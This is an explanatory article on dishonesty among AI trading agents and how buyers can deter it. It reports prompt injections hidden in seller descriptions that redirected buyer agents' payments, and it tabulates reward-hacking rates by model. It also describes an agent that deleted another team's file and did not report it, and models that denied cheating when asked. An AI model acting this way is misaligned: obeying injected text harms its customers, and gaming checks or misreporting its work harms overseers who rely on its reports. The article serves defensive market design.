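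The right response to an alarm depends on the cost of a mistake. At $5 per thousand impressions, a publisher that doesn't bill advertisers for 980 real readers loses $4.90. A shop that blocks 980 real visitors could easily lose hundreds of pounds in sales. The shop would do better to ask flagged visitors for further proof when they pay.

### Lies and fast offers in a simulated market

Detectors do not help against a seller's agent that identifies itself honestly and then lies about its goods. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to study this without cheating real customers. In its larger version, AI agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The customers' agents searched for businesses, asked questions, received offers and paid.

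Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as flautas at a restaurant with live music. A purchase had value only if it met every requirement. When the search returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for their customers.

The researchers then gave some businesses dishonest descriptions. These contained fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors, or prompt injections, which are commands hidden in text to take control of the agent that reads it.

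| Model that bought for the customer | Effect of the dishonest descriptions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Little |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little, except from the more forceful commands |
| GPT-4o | Commands often redirected all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Commands often redirected all payments; fake awards and reviews also worked |

But the models that resisted lies were still poor at comparing offers. Across all the models, customers' agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. Sonnet 4.5, the hardest to fool, took the first offer every time in some tests. In a real market, this would favour a reseller that quotes a price before checking whether it has any stock.

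When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

The experiment measured how easily buyers' agents were fooled. It can't show how often sellers' agents would lie, because the researchers wrote the lies themselves. Each deal ended with the payment, so no seller could fail to deliver and no customer could ask for a refund or warn others. The agents did not learn from earlier purchases. The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well resist the same tricks, though dishonest sellers can also use newer models to write better tricks.

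### Cheating rates vary within one company

Other tests measure how often agents cheat without anyone telling them to. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means passing the check on a task without doing the task properly. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports cheating rates for 20 models across 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

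| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Chance could explain the difference between 0.8% and 1.1%, but not the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Google's three models range from 8% to almost 63%, so a buyer learns little from knowing which company developed an agent's model. A signed request may reveal even less, because it identifies the agent's operator, which could switch to a cheaper model and keep the same key.

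It is unclear how far these rates apply to trade. In one scenario in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. An advertising agent whose only target was a low price per impression might take a similar shortcut and fill the hotel chain's order with ads on worthless websites.

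But a software chore has no buyer and seller with opposing interests. A reseller might instruct its agent to describe refurbished kettles as new, and the cheating rate on chores doesn't show whether the model would obey. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the argument that such cheating is a warning about settings where the stakes are higher. That seems reasonable for a model that cheats in half its runs. A low rate is weaker evidence of honest trading, because it comes from different work under different instructions. A more useful test would give the same models damaged goods to sell and count how often they disclose the damage.

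Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own tests of what models can do and found some in every one, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke the rules or took shortcuts in AISI's cybersecurity tests, with GPT-5.4 doing so at a rate of 14.1%. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked.

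### Paying only for honest work

A buyer can discourage cheating without knowing how honest an agent is, by making cheating cost more than it earns. For example, the hotel chain's agent might buy 1,000 sales leads for €4,000. Each lead is the contact details of a person who has asked about a trip to Portugal, and finding one costs the seller €3. Even an honest seller's list has about 2% bad leads, because people mistype their phone numbers. A dishonest seller invents 80 of the leads, which saves it €240 and raises the share of bad leads to about 10%.

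The chain phones 20 leads chosen at random and refuses to pay if three or more are bad. An honest seller would lose its payment on fewer than 1% of orders, but the dishonest seller would lose it on nearly a third. These 20 calls are enough to make the fraud unprofitable, because it would save the dishonest seller €240 but cost it more than €1,200 on average in lost payments.

The threshold has to allow for honest errors. If the chain refused to pay whenever it found even one bad lead, an honest seller would go unpaid on a third of its orders.

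The calls work only because the chain has not paid yet. If it had paid in advance and the seller had disappeared, the same 20 calls would reveal the fraud, but the chain could not get its money back. Random audits therefore need to be combined with a way to take money from a cheat.

| Remedy | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking delivery | Goods that the buyer can inspect, such as a kettle | The buyer can't inspect an ad shown to a stranger |
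| Delayed payment | Work that the buyer can check within days | A dishonest buyer can invent a complaint |
| Deposits | Sellers that need to be paid early | They tie up money and keep out small sellers |
| Reputation | Repeated small purchases | A cheat can start again under a new name |
| Random audits | Large batches of similar items | They miss rare fakes and need somebody who can recognise one |

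Delayed payment moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. The hotel chain could falsely report that the leads were bad and keep the €4,000. Uber's unpaid bills show how such a dispute can hurt small suppliers. A third party could hold the money until the audit is finished, but it would also need to repeat some of the phone calls if the two sides disagreed. Someone would also have to decide disputes over a deposit.

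Checking reputation takes fewer resources than either, but a seller can behave well on fifty small orders and then cheat on a large one. If unrelated agents share a signing key, they also share a reputation. Ratings should come from completed purchases, not from the seller's own description, since fake reviews fooled some of the models in Microsoft's market.

An auditor can also plant tests with known answers. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) puts opportunities to cheat into software tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one, without relying on people or other AI models to notice. Similarly, a buyer that hires an agent to check 1,000 addresses could include 20 that it already knows are wrong. If the agent marks all 1,000 as correct, the buyer knows that it didn't check them properly. The agent that chose the supplier should not run these tests, because it may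 earn a commission on the deal.

Auditors should be careful about who sees the results, because agents that see a cheat may copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% did. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

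Competing sellers usually can't read each other's work, so cheating may spread more slowly among them than among Vaid's teammates. The risk is greater when one company runs many agents with a shared memory, or when a marketplace publishes the details of rejected work. A marketplace could instead publish only the seller's name and the penalty, and give the details to fraud investigators alone.
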